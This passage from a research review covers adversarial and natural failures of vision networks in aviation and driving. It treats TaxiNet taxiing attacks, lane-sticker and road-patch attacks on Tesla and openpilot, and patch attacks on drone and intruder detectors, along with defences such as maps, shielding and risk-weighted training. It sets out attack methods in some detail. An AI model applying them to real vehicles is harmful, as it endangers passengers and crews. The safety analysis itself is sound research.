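With a limit of 0.040, pushing the rudder command the same way in every frame was enough to send the aircraft off the left side. At 0.035 a constant push was too weak, but the search found an attack that turned the aircraft right first, then sharply left across the centerline and off the taxiway. When the researchers allowed six strengths of push, up to the same limit, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centerline until it ran off the taxiway after 46 frames.

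Momentum may not explain all of this. In the simplified equations above, swinging the aircraft gains an attacker almost nothing, because the steering damps each swing before the next one can build on it. The comparison is only rough, since the simulated Cessna had a different steering law and more complicated dynamics, but the network's sensitivity also changed. Julian and colleagues noticed that the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two painted dashes, where perturbations changed the rudder command much more than in earlier frames.

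When the attack was replayed from other starting points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway if it did not. A fixed sequence of perturbations can therefore fail if the aircraft starts a few meters farther along. An attacker who could adapt to the aircraft's position would be less affected. A second search method, deep Q-learning, produced a rule for choosing perturbations from any starting position, which also drove the aircraft off the taxiway at 0.035.

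The attack is entirely digital and white-box, and the attacker must track the aircraft's position and rewrite the network's input every second, which paint on a taxiway cannot do. The experiment is more useful for what it reveals about the network. The researchers reconstructed what the camera would have seen and found that the perturbations had darkened the taxiway's edge lines until they were hard to make out. Worn edge lines and long gaps between dashes are common at airports, and a developer could test the network on both.

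### Failures without an attacker

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for failures under ordinary conditions in Boeing's network. Boeing did not tell the university researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they did not know where the training data had gaps. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions, runs them in a simulator and records which ones break a requirement. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day.

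Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Many test runs started farther away, up to 8 meters, so the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters and then required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. The starts included headings up to 30 degrees off, so these rates don't estimate everyday performance, but a good system could have passed every run. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading in the failed runs, every run passed, which showed that the failures came from the network and not the steering law.

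The researchers found three main causes of poor performance. The network did badly in dim early-morning light. It also steered the aircraft off the runway near an intersection with another runway, where the centerline and edge markings were obscured. The third cause was harder to find, because performance was erratic on clear afternoons even though the images were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared.

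The shadow is a useful natural example because it stays in view from one frame to the next and can push the estimate the same way each time, as a sequence attack must. A tire mark that the researchers added to the runway had a negligible effect, so this network was not equally sensitive to everything dark on the pavement.

Retraining helped, but unevenly. The researchers replaced the training images with the same number of new ones from more varied conditions.

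| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network was better at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several meters there, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway. Adding intersection images to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

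### Mapping the unsafe starting positions

Running simulations one by one can miss failures that occur only from a few starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead calculated the whole set of starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. Let $l$ be the distance to the edge of the safe area, negative once the aircraft is outside it. The value of a starting state $x$ is the smallest distance that the aircraft reaches along its path $\zeta_x$:

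$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} l(\zeta_x(\tau))$$

A state $x$ is unsafe if $V(x)$ is zero or less. The method computes each state's value from the values of the states the aircraft could reach a moment later, so it needs only one rendered image per point on a grid of positions and headings, rather than a full simulation from each point. The calculation took about 6.5 hours. The researchers estimated that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days.

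Using the map, the researchers found a failure directly relevant to altered markings. From some positions on the right of the runway, the aircraft steered toward a painted strip at the side as if it were the centerline, and ran off the runway. When the researchers covered the strip in the image with a patch of runway color, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at night, because the strip was too dark to see. When they brightened only the strip in the night image, the position error grew with the brightness. A random search needed an average of 145 simulations to find this failure once.

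That strip was a normal marking in an unlucky position, not one designed to mislead a network. Its effect was much the same as researchers have produced in cars with stickers on the road. Of all the TaxiNet results, this one gives the best reason to think a physical attack could work, because the misleading feature was fixed to the ground and kept its effect as the aircraft moved, though only from certain positions.

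The failures were also asymmetric because the camera was mounted on the right wing. An aircraft left of the centerline had a wider view of the runway and could recover from more headings than one right of it.

### Time of day, cloud and failure warnings

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) reports a larger study, covering five runways, three times of day and two cloud conditions. Overcast skies made little difference, and the aircraft's evening shadow did not significantly affect the network. The performance of Boeing's network, by contrast, varied strongly with clouds and shadows. The two networks had different designs and training images, so the failures of one version of TaxiNet do not reliably predict those of another.

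The study also shows that the size of the network's error is a weak measure of danger. The aircraft recovered from some states in which the network made a large error, but left the runway from others in which the error was small. A test that only checks whether each estimate is within some tolerance would get both cases wrong.

The researchers used the unsafe states to train a second network that warns when an image is likely to lead to a failure. At San Francisco, which was not in its training data, the network caught 99.9% of the dangerous images at the strict setting, but about 30% of its judgments were wrong, nearly all of them false alarms. It also did poorly on a test runway with yellow lines, which were absent from its training images.

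When the aircraft slowed slightly at each warning, the share of unsafe states fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. Some of that gain may be only a delay, because the analysis covered 10 seconds and a slower aircraft travels less far in that time. Some of the remaining unsafe states were too close to the edge for any steering to help.

To estimate the effect of light, Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and counted how often TaxiNet confused one position or heading with another. It classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. They then used these error rates in a model of the aircraft's motion over two periods of 20 steps. For an aircraft that very probably started on the centerline and pointed straight ahead, the worst-case probability of straying too far was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Using all the images together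 gave 31%.

The model draws each error at random, based only on the aircraft's current state and the lighting. This is reasonable for some kinds of noise, but a shadow or misleading marking can cause the same error many times in a row, and an attacker would try to make that happen. The 3% figure for bright light therefore does not bound what happens under attack.

### Shielding the controls

Another approach is to restrict steering when the network may be wrong. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network returns a set of possible states instead of one estimate. A technique called conformal prediction uses separate labeled images to make each set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" then allows a steering command only if it is acceptably safe for every state in the set.

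The system had 15 possible states and three commands (left, right and straight). Shielding generally made the vehicle less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. At the 95% setting, it could also complete more runs than a vehicle with an ordinary shield. At 99% and above, the sets often grew so large that no command was safe for every state in them, and the vehicle got stuck. Stopping and alerting the crew may be acceptable on a taxiway, but an attacker who can trigger this at will could block traffic.

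The 95% figure assumes that new images resemble the ones used to set it, but an attacker deliberately supplies images that don't. The shield also changes which positions the vehicle visits, so Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work. Their images came from a simulated Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot, on a model taxiway.

### Simulated cameras and tiny images

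A proof that the aircraft always stays on the runway needs a mathematical description of what the camera sees at every position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) proposes training a second network to draw the runway image for any position and heading, then joining it to the taxiing network. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for other variation in the image. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) extends the analysis to several control steps at once, because errors build up when a tool bounds each step separately.

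The taxiing problem remains a standard test for these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes it, still with four inputs, but the task is only to check whether the network's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model.

A guarantee of this kind covers only the images that the second network can generate. Akinwande and colleagues trained a better image generator for the taxiing problem and reduced the typical pixel error from about 0.041 to 0.032. If their pixel scale matches the one in the stress-testing experiment, the remaining error is about as large as the perturbation that drove the aircraft off the taxiway. This does not make the proofs wrong, because generator error is far less harmful than an optimized perturbation of the same size, but the proofs do not rule out an attack of that size. The generator was also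 trained on simulated images, and no proof connects it to a real camera.

The tiny images limit the conclusions in two ways. Shrinking a picture to 8 by 16 pixels removes fine texture, so many printed patterns that could mislead a larger network would not affect this one. A small input also gives a digital attack fewer values to change. In the linear example from the first section, a deliberate perturbation has a larger effect than random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, which is 11 for 128 pixels and about 465 for the 360-by-200 color images in the reachability studies. A pixel change of 0.028 is therefore not a safe limit for a network that uses the full camera image.

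The stress test, the VerifAI study and the reachability maps all used images from the X-Plane simulator, and most of the networks were trained on X-Plane images too. Simulated shadows, worn paint and wet pavement may look different from real ones, so a real system could perform better or worse than these results suggest. Julian and colleagues proposed checking the simulator against a real aircraft on a taxiway, testing large skid marks and puddles, and adding a second camera on the left wing. None of the later TaxiNet studies described here tested an altered marking on real pavement.

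## Lane-sticker attacks on cars and what carries over to taxiways

Some cars also use learned vision to follow painted lines, and researchers have tested them on real pavement with altered markings. The best-known experiment made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane.

### The Tesla experiment

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes work by Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security team, on a Model S 75 with 2018 software. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, and its Autosteer mode keeps the car in its lane. The team broke into its own car's computer to replace camera images with altered ones and read the lane detector's output. The attack itself was black-box and would not require tampering with a target car.

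They first tried to hide a lane line. Strong digital noise over the line removed it from the output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would have noticed even the smallest change that worked, so the team concluded that hiding a line discreetly would be difficult. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

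The researchers then tried to exploit the network's tolerance for worn lane lines. A network that can complete a line from fragments may also detect one where none exists. When they added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. For the road test, they put small stickers on the pavement of an intersection, where the painted lines stop. The car, in Autosteer, treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. Halfway across, it mistook the left line of the road ahead for its right line and drove into the oncoming lane.

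Tesla did not dispute that the car had followed the stickers. In a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, it said the researchers had altered the car's physical surroundings and called the result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* adds that the report earned no bug bounty, although Tesla praised the effort behind it. Enrique Dans, a business-school professor whom the outlet consulted, compared the stickers to a booby trap and saw no software bug.

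### The peer-reviewed follow-up

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), a team from the same lab and from universities, repeated the attack on the same car model and software. Instead of using trial and error, they searched by computer for marks that produced a strong false line but were faint to the human eye. They described each candidate mark by its physical dimensions rather than in pixels so that it could be reproduced on a road. Across five camera images, the best score ranged from 108 on dirty ground to 579 on clean ground with nothing else in view.

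The marks made the car swerve 5.1 meters at a crossroads and continue in the oncoming lane at just over 40 kilometers per hour. Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the attack could change the car's behavior, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not react in time, because the swerve took 0.918 seconds and reactions to unexpected events take at least 1.2 seconds. The swerve time is hard to believe and was probably calculated rather than measured. Moving 5.1 meters sideways in 0.918 seconds would take a steady sideways acceleration of about 1.2 g, which is more than ordinary tires can deliver. The experiment shows that the car followed the marks, but not whether an alert driver would have corrected the swerve in time.

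Both road tests of steering also took place where the real lines had run out.

### The Dirty Road Patch

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied the harder case of a road with intact lane lines. They targeted openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to ordinary cars. Its code is public, so they could mount a white-box attack.

As with TaxiNet, one bad image has almost no effect. Openpilot limits how fast the steering angle can change, so a completely wrong output on one frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters at 72 kilometers per hour. To attack many frames in a row, the researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict where the attack would have taken it, and generated the later images from that position. They couldn't calculate gradients through the steering software, so they optimized the pattern to bend the detected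 lane lines instead. The pattern looked like a stained repair patch in shades of gray dimmer than the lane lines, and it left those lines visible.

They tested it on 40 clips of real driving, pushing the car once toward each side, for 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car moved far enough to leave its lane (0.735 meters on a highway, 0.285 on a local road) within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern had to be, and they took about 0.9 seconds on average. These patches were 5.4 meters wide and 24 to 36 meters long. Smaller patches and simpler methods succeeded less often.

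| Attack | Success, 12 m long | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Road Patch | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Patch optimized for a single frame | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Drawn white lines | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

For comparison with the Tesla result, the last row shows that short false lines rarely worked on openpilot where real lines competed with them, even though the researchers tried every position and kept the best. Other models may be easier to mislead. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models* reports that several failed when someone simply drew a white line on the road.

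Sato and colleagues measured the success rates by digitally inserting patches into recorded footage. They also printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale, and openpilot's camera unit produced a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 they had designed for. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or a truck from all 18 starting positions. They never placed a patch on a full-size road in front of a moving car. In the test with a real Toyota Camry, they injected the false lane directly into the software, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs.

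The Camry test is still useful as evidence about backup systems. Automatic emergency braking never activated, and the collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same lane detector as the steering. An aircraft alarm that relied on the same network as the steering would have this weakness too.

### Newer tests

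Recent tests on real cars leave open whether factory-fitted lane keeping is vulnerable. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a trial in which sunlight passing through openings in a canopy cast bright stripes on the pavement. A 2022 Honda Civic with an add-on openpilot device followed them out of its lane and into cardboard barriers. However, the test lane was 1.6 meters wide, less than half the width of a normal highway lane and narrower than the car, so the result is weak evidence about real roads. In simulation, a single false line never caused an accident, because the software fell back on the curb or the real marking. Accidents required two false lines, which together looked like a lane. Tracking the lines over time stopped between 58.5% and 68% of the false lanes.

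The broadest evidence on factory-fitted systems concerns traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading US brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

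They found a likely reason in the cars' memory. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed it. Suppose that an attack fools the camera with probability $q$ on each of $n$ separate looks, and that the looks are independent. The chances of hiding a real sign and of planting a false one are then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^n, \qquad P_{\text{plant}} = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.5$ and ten looks, hiding succeeds about once in a thousand tries, and planting succeeds almost every time. Real looks are not independent, but Wang and colleagues also conclude that hiding is never easier than planting with this kind of memory. Memory would therefore help a taxiing system cope with a briefly hidden centerline, but it could make a briefly detected false one more harmful.

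Work on complete driving systems also shows that fooling the network is often not enough to make a car drive unsafely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that caused misdetection rates above 70% but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were running. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches cause wrong outputs that lead to unsafe driving.

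Failures can also occur without an attacker. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated shadows, reflections, tire marks and similar distractions. Lane detectors lost only 5.3% in accuracy on average, and 7.2% with shadows, which had the largest effect. But in closed-loop simulation, such illusions led to wrong decisions and accidents.

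### Following one line instead of two

None of these experiments involved an aircraft, and a car following stickers is not evidence that an aircraft would, because the networks, training images and steering laws all differ. The car tests can only help researchers choose what to test on a taxiway, and how useful they are for that depends on how similar the two settings are.

The trade-off in training is the premise that carries over best to taxiways. Taxiway paint wears, and rubber, water and snow cover it, so a developer will want a network that can find the centerline from fragments. If Keen Lab's explanation is right, such a network may also accept false fragments. The simulated aircraft that followed a painted strip beside the runway is an early hint of this.

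The layout of the lines is different, and this cuts both ways. A car usually steers between two lines, while an aircraft follows a single one. Openpilot could fall back on a second boundary when one false line appeared, but a network that only looks for a centerline has no such fallback unless it also uses the taxiway's edges. On the other hand, the Tesla attack needed a gap in the markings. Taxiway centerlines are normally continuous and run through junctions, where the difficulty is choosing among several real lines. (The gaps between dashes in the TaxiNet stress test were those of a runway centerline.)

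The difference in line color offers little protection. Taxiway lines are yellow and most lane lines in these experiments were white, so a pattern optimized for a road may need changes to work on a taxiway. But an attacker can use yellow as easily as white, and the small TaxiNet network in the stress test received only grayscale images.

Camera position matters more. A car's camera sits about 1.3 meters above the road, while an airliner's could be several meters up on the nose, a wing or the tail. From a height of 5 meters, a flat mark 15 meters ahead looks about 3.5 times as long as it does from 1.3 meters. The higher camera captures more pixels of a misleading pattern, but also more of the detail that distinguishes it from paint. The Dirty Road Patch attack also depended on predicting the camera's path. Camera height and steering vary between aircraft types, so a pattern made for one type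 could fail on another.

### Access, maps and the room for error

Of the assumptions behind the road attacks, easy access to the surface most clearly fails for taxiways. Anyone can drive up to a public intersection, but taxiways are fenced off, and airports with airline service inspect their pavement at least daily, partly to remove loose objects that an engine could suck in. A patch 24 meters long would be hard to lay and unlikely to last, though a small sticker might survive longer. The shadow attack doesn't require touching the pavement, but its shadows reached only tens of meters, and airports keep the ground beside taxiways clear of most fixed objects.

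Maps are also a more practical defense for aircraft than for cars. Sato and colleagues point out that a stored map could expose a false lane, but that carmakers would have to survey every road and keep the map updated, and driver-assistance systems generally did without one. Keen Lab found that the Tesla built its map from its own lane detections, so the map could not act as an independent check. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks on maps of this kind using roadside objects. An airport is small, and surveyors have already mapped it. With a satellite position accurate to a meter or two, software could detect a 5-meter departure from the mapped centerline, though probably not a 1-meter one.

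The Tesla was doing about 22 knots, which is within the range of airliner taxi speeds. Airliners taxi at around 10 knots in turns and up to 20 or 30 on long straight stretches. The standard TaxiNet test case, at 5 meters per second (about 10 knots), is at the slow end of that range.

A taxiing aircraft has much more room sideways than a car. An Airbus A320's main wheels span about 9 meters, which leaves 3 meters on each side of a 15-meter-wide taxiway. That is four times the margin in the highway scenarios and ten times the margin on local roads. If the aircraft followed a false line that diverged by 5 degrees, it would travel 34 meters before a wheel reached the edge, which takes 7 seconds at 10 knots and a little over 3 at 20. With the 2.5-second reaction time from the car study, the crew would have more than 4 seconds to correct the path at 10 knots, but less than 1 at 20. A wingtip could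 also hit something before a wheel leaves the pavement.

Tesla's argument that a human can take over is stronger on a taxiway than on a road, at least at low speed. Airliners have two trained pilots, who only need to see that the nose is leaving the centerline, even if they don't recognize a sticker as an attack. But they also run checklists and talk to controllers while taxiing, and may watch the line less closely once a system steers for them. At night or in fog, they may not see the line much better than the camera does. An aircraft without a pilot on board would lose this protection unless someone supervised it remotely.

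## Attacks on the detection of other aircraft in flight

In flight, the cameras have to find other aircraft, and an attacker has no painted lines to alter. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that collision avoidance is the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision. Existing systems mostly rely on transponders, radar or broadcast positions. Cameras could take over the pilot's job of watching for aircraft that broadcast nothing, and they are light enough for small drones.

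### From a few pixels to a maneuver

ViSafe, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, runs the whole detect-and-avoid chain on board a drone. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, describe these steps:

1. Software aligns two successive frames to cancel the camera's own motion.
2. A network marks possible aircraft in the aligned frames and estimates the distance to each one. It then takes a second look at small crops around the best candidates.
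3. A separate classifier throws out crops that do not look like aircraft.
4. A tracker links each detection to the same object in the previous frame.
5. Kalman filters combine the tracks from several cameras into a direction, a distance and a velocity.
6. A controller checks whether the aircraft will stay far enough apart and, if not, changes the drone's speed or heading.

The tracking step is necessary because a single image does not show where an intruder is going. According to AIcrowd's *airborne object tracking challenge*, predicting a conflict usually requires analyzing motion over time. But motion is a poor cue for finding an intruder on a collision course, because the aircraft stays at almost the same point in the image and only grows. Methods that look for differences between frames therefore fail. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) provides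 55,521 images of this case.

ViSafe's controller calculates a danger score from the distance $d$ to the intruder and its rate of change $\dot{d}$:

$$h = c + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\dot{d}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the required separation, and $c$, $n$ and $k$ are tuning constants. The score rises as the intruder gets closer or approaches faster. The controller makes the smallest change to the planned flight that satisfies $\dot{h} \le -\lambda h$, which keeps $h$ at or below zero if it starts there.

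Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee holds only if the perception system is always accurate and never misses an intruder. An attacker can therefore defeat the guarantee by fooling the detector, without attacking the controller. The distance estimate is also a weak point, because the network derives it from the image, and the researchers found it noisier than the direction estimate. As with the runway's width, an intruder that looks too small will seem too far away.

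### Missed, late and false detections

A missed detection does the most harm when the aircraft has just enough time left to escape. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) simulated an aircraft that avoids intruders by climbing or descending at 8 meters per second. They counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 50 meters vertically and 100 meters horizontally. If both start at the same height, opening a 50-meter gap takes just over six seconds, plus the time needed to start the climb. A miss 30 seconds before the collision does little harm because the detector will get many more chances, while a detection two seconds before is too late to help.

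An attack could therefore do harm by delaying a detection, without hiding the intruder for the whole encounter. Suppose a tracker confirms an intruder after three detections in a row, and the detector succeeds in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the others. The average number of frames until confirmation is

$$N = \frac{1-p^3}{p^3(1-p)}$$

At ViSafe's eight frames per second, confirmation takes about half a second if $p = 0.9$, 1.8 seconds if $p = 0.5$ and 6.4 seconds if $p = 0.3$. Its designers calculated that ViSafe could reliably detect a fast fixed-wing drone from 525 meters away, which leaves only 13 seconds before a collision in a head-on approach at 144 kilometers per hour.

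False detections mainly reduce efficiency, so Corso and colleagues left them out of their risk calculation. This is reasonable in a simulation with one intruder. But in busy airspace, a needless climb could bring the aircraft closer to another one, and a crew that gets frequent false alarms may stop trusting the system. Kapoor and colleagues report that false detections often disrupted their safety controller. Requiring three detections in a row removes most random false detections, but not a false intruder that an attacker can keep in the image.

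Developers have to trade misses against false alarms. In AIcrowd's final leaderboard, the top entry detected 95% of encounters with about 0.30 false alarms per hour. Another entry by the same participant had fewer false alarms, 0.23 per hour, but detected only 91%.

### How many pixels an attacker can change

A Cessna Skyhawk has a wingspan of about 11 meters. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, at a distance of 2 kilometers, the wingspan covers

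$$w = \frac{fW}{d} = \frac{2{,}000 \times 11}{2{,}000} = 11 \text{ pixels}$$

A patch one meter across covers a single pixel. That pixel records the average light from the whole patch, so any pattern on the patch blends into one color.

The patch gets larger in the image as the aircraft approach each other, but by then less time remains to act on a detection. The table assumes a head-on encounter in which each aircraft flies at 50 meters per second.

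| Distance | Time to collision | 11 m wingspan | 1 m patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 20 s | 11 px | 1 px |
| 1,000 m | 10 s | 22 px | 2 px |
| 625 m | 6 s | 35 px | 3 px |
| 250 m | 2.5 s | 88 px | 8 px |

ViSafe needs an object to span about 14 pixels for reliable tracking. With the camera in this example, the Cessna reaches that size at about 1,570 meters. The patch would have to prevent detection from there to about 625 meters, and over that range it would be at most about three pixels wide. Optimized patterns need more detail than that, so a small patch is unlikely to hide a distant light aircraft. A larger airplane has room for a larger patch, but it also becomes detectable from farther away.

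Painting the entire intruder would change more pixels, but at these distances the paint could do little more than alter the aircraft's overall brightness and color, which is ordinary camouflage. Contrast with the background matters a great deal. In ViSafe's simulations, 10% of encounters ended in a near mid-air collision when the intruder was above the horizon, compared with 91% when it was below the horizon, against the ground. The real test flights followed the same pattern, with near mid-air collisions in none of six above the horizon and four of six below. The intruder was unaltered in all of these tests, so an ordinary background was already a severe problem for this system.

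A digital attack does not face the same limits, because it can alter any of the 1.25 million pixels in a ViSafe frame, including the background around the intruder, by an amount too small to see. But an attacker with access to the camera's image hardly needs an adversarial example. The intruder covers so few pixels that the attacker could remove it by overwriting them with sky, and no person is checking the image for tampering. The main defense against a digital attack is therefore to protect the link between the camera and the computer, since even a more robust network could not detect an intruder that has been removed from the image.

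### AVOIDDS and what detection scores leave out

*AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark for both detecting and avoiding other aircraft. It consists of 72,000 images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, a baseline detector, and a closed-loop simulator of encounters between two aircraft. The images show three types of intruder aircraft under six cloud conditions around four US airports.

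The baseline detector, a YOLOv8 model, had an average precision of 0.866 on the test images. A second detector, trained on only 6,944 images, all from good weather near Palo Alto before 3 p.m., scored 0.764.

They then ran each detector through 8,640 simulated encounters. The aircraft flew straight, nearly head-on paths that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically, if neither had maneuvered. When the detector found the intruder, a controller looked up the best climb or descent in a precomputed table. Near mid-air collisions still occurred in 14.3% of encounters with the baseline detector and 16.5% with the second. With samples this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the baseline, which had the better detection score, was also safer overall.

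The link breaks down when the baseline results are split by intruder type.

| Intruder | Average precision | Time steps with an alert | Near mid-air collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 12.4% | 15.7% |
| King Air C90 | 0.852 | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| Boeing 737-800 | 0.983 | 28.0% | 14.1% |

The Boeing was by far the easiest to detect and set off the most alerts, but it was involved in slightly more near collisions than the much smaller King Air. With 2,880 encounters per type, the gap of 0.9 percentage points could easily be chance, but much better detection still did not measurably reduce near collisions. The detector may have found the Boeing mostly in frames where an earlier warning was no longer needed, or the remaining near collisions may have had other causes. Running the same encounters with perfect detection, as Fremont and colleagues did for taxiing, would show how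 many near collisions the detector caused.

Recall, the share of intruders that a detector finds, was even less useful for predicting near collisions. The second detector had the higher recall (0.928 against 0.907) but also had more near collisions.

A drop in average precision is therefore a weak measure of danger, like the size of an error in taxiing. A few missed detections at the wrong moment could cause a collision but barely lower the score, while an attack that removes many detections of nearby aircraft could lower it sharply and change few outcomes.

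Two features of AVOIDDS limit its use for testing attacks. Its intruders are close, on average about 400 meters away for the two smaller types and 600 for the Boeing. At the simulated speeds, two aircraft meeting head-on close a 500-meter gap in about four seconds. The baseline is also less precise beyond 500 meters, where a detection is most useful. Its average precision was 0.714 there, compared with 0.942 between 150 and 500 meters.

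The simulator also supplies the intruder's position once the detector has found it, as if the intruder had answered a radio query. An attack that only shifted the detector's bounding box would therefore have no effect in this simulator, though it could affect a system that relies on the camera alone. *Vision-based Non-Cooperative Intruder Detect and Avoid using Deep Learning Techniques* describes a design that passes the intruder's position in the image directly to a second network, which chooses the maneuver.

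### Training on the errors that matter most

Ordinary training penalizes a harmless miss as much as a dangerous one. Corso and colleagues changed this by first calculating how much each miss would cost. They described an encounter by a state $s$, which includes the height difference between the aircraft and the time until they meet, and let $\rho(s, \epsilon)$ be the risk of making error $\epsilon$ in that state, with $\epsilon = 1$ for a miss and 0 for a detection. The importance of detecting the intruder in state $s$ is then approximately

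$$w(s) = \rho(s, 1) - \rho(s, 0)$$

If a collision is unavoidable, both terms are high and their difference is close to zero. The difference is largest when detecting the other aircraft now would still prevent the collision.

The researchers used the risk in two ways. They added it to the training loss, which rewards the network for being confident where detection matters, and they generated more training images of the states with high $w$. They tested the detectors on 1,000 simulated encounters, with three training runs for each method. The new loss alone had only a slight effect, while the additional images alone reduced near mid-air collisions by 33% and both methods together reduced them by 37%.

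On ordinary test images, recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision (the share of detections that are real) from 0.78 to 0.79. The new detector found about as many intruders as before. It was safer because more of those detections came at times when they made a difference, not because it called everything an aircraft. A test that reported only precision and recall would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

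Corso and colleagues did not test this training under attack, so whether it helps against an attacker is unknown. It strengthens the detector in the states where an attacker would most want a miss. But the risk calculation assumes that misses occur at the rates of an unattacked detector, whereas an attack could cause one miss after another. The method has a setting, $\alpha$, that gives more weight to bad sequences of errors, and at its maximum only the worst sequence counts. In a simpler experiment, in which a network balanced a pendulum from camera images, setting $\alpha$ too high made the results worse. The researchers suggest that if the worst is assumed to always happen, failure looks unavoidable from every state, so training does not reward accuracy in any of them.

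### Direct tests on intruder detectors

A realistic attack study could use AWS's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset*, which has 4,943 flight sequences of about two minutes each and more than 5.9 million images in total. ViSafe's detector was trained on it. Researchers have added simulated weather and sensor faults to the images, but no one appears to have published an adversarial attack on a detector trained on this dataset or on AVOIDDS, so there is no perturbation size or success rate to report for a detect-and-avoid system.

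The closest evidence comes from a Politecnico di Torino master's thesis on drone detection, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection* (Quaranta, 2025). Quaranta first tested ten published patches and found that they had limited effect on new models. He then optimized his own patterns against three YOLO detectors in a white-box, digital attack. Software covered the drone's entire visible surface with the pattern, with no limit on how much each pixel could change.

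An attack succeeded if the detector missed the drone or gave it a confidence below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, the best pattern in each of three color schemes succeeded in 53% to 66% of cases. At 0.90, all three reached 100%, but that figure means little without knowing how many unaltered drones would also have scored below 0.90.

The patterns transferred only partly to other models. One that Quaranta optimized against YOLOv5 lowered that model's recall from 0.96 to 0.34, YOLOv8's from 0.91 to 0.49, and YOLOv10's from 0.91 to 0.64. A black-box attacker could therefore expect some success, at least against related detectors and on images like these.

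The test images are the main reason not to apply these numbers to detect and avoid. Quaranta used only 100 and chose them by hand to exclude drones too small for a pattern to have a meaningful effect, but an intruder detector has to find small, distant objects. He also tried a pattern on video, again altering each frame digitally, and saw it suppress detections for much of the clip, but he did not measure the effect or print the pattern on a real drone.

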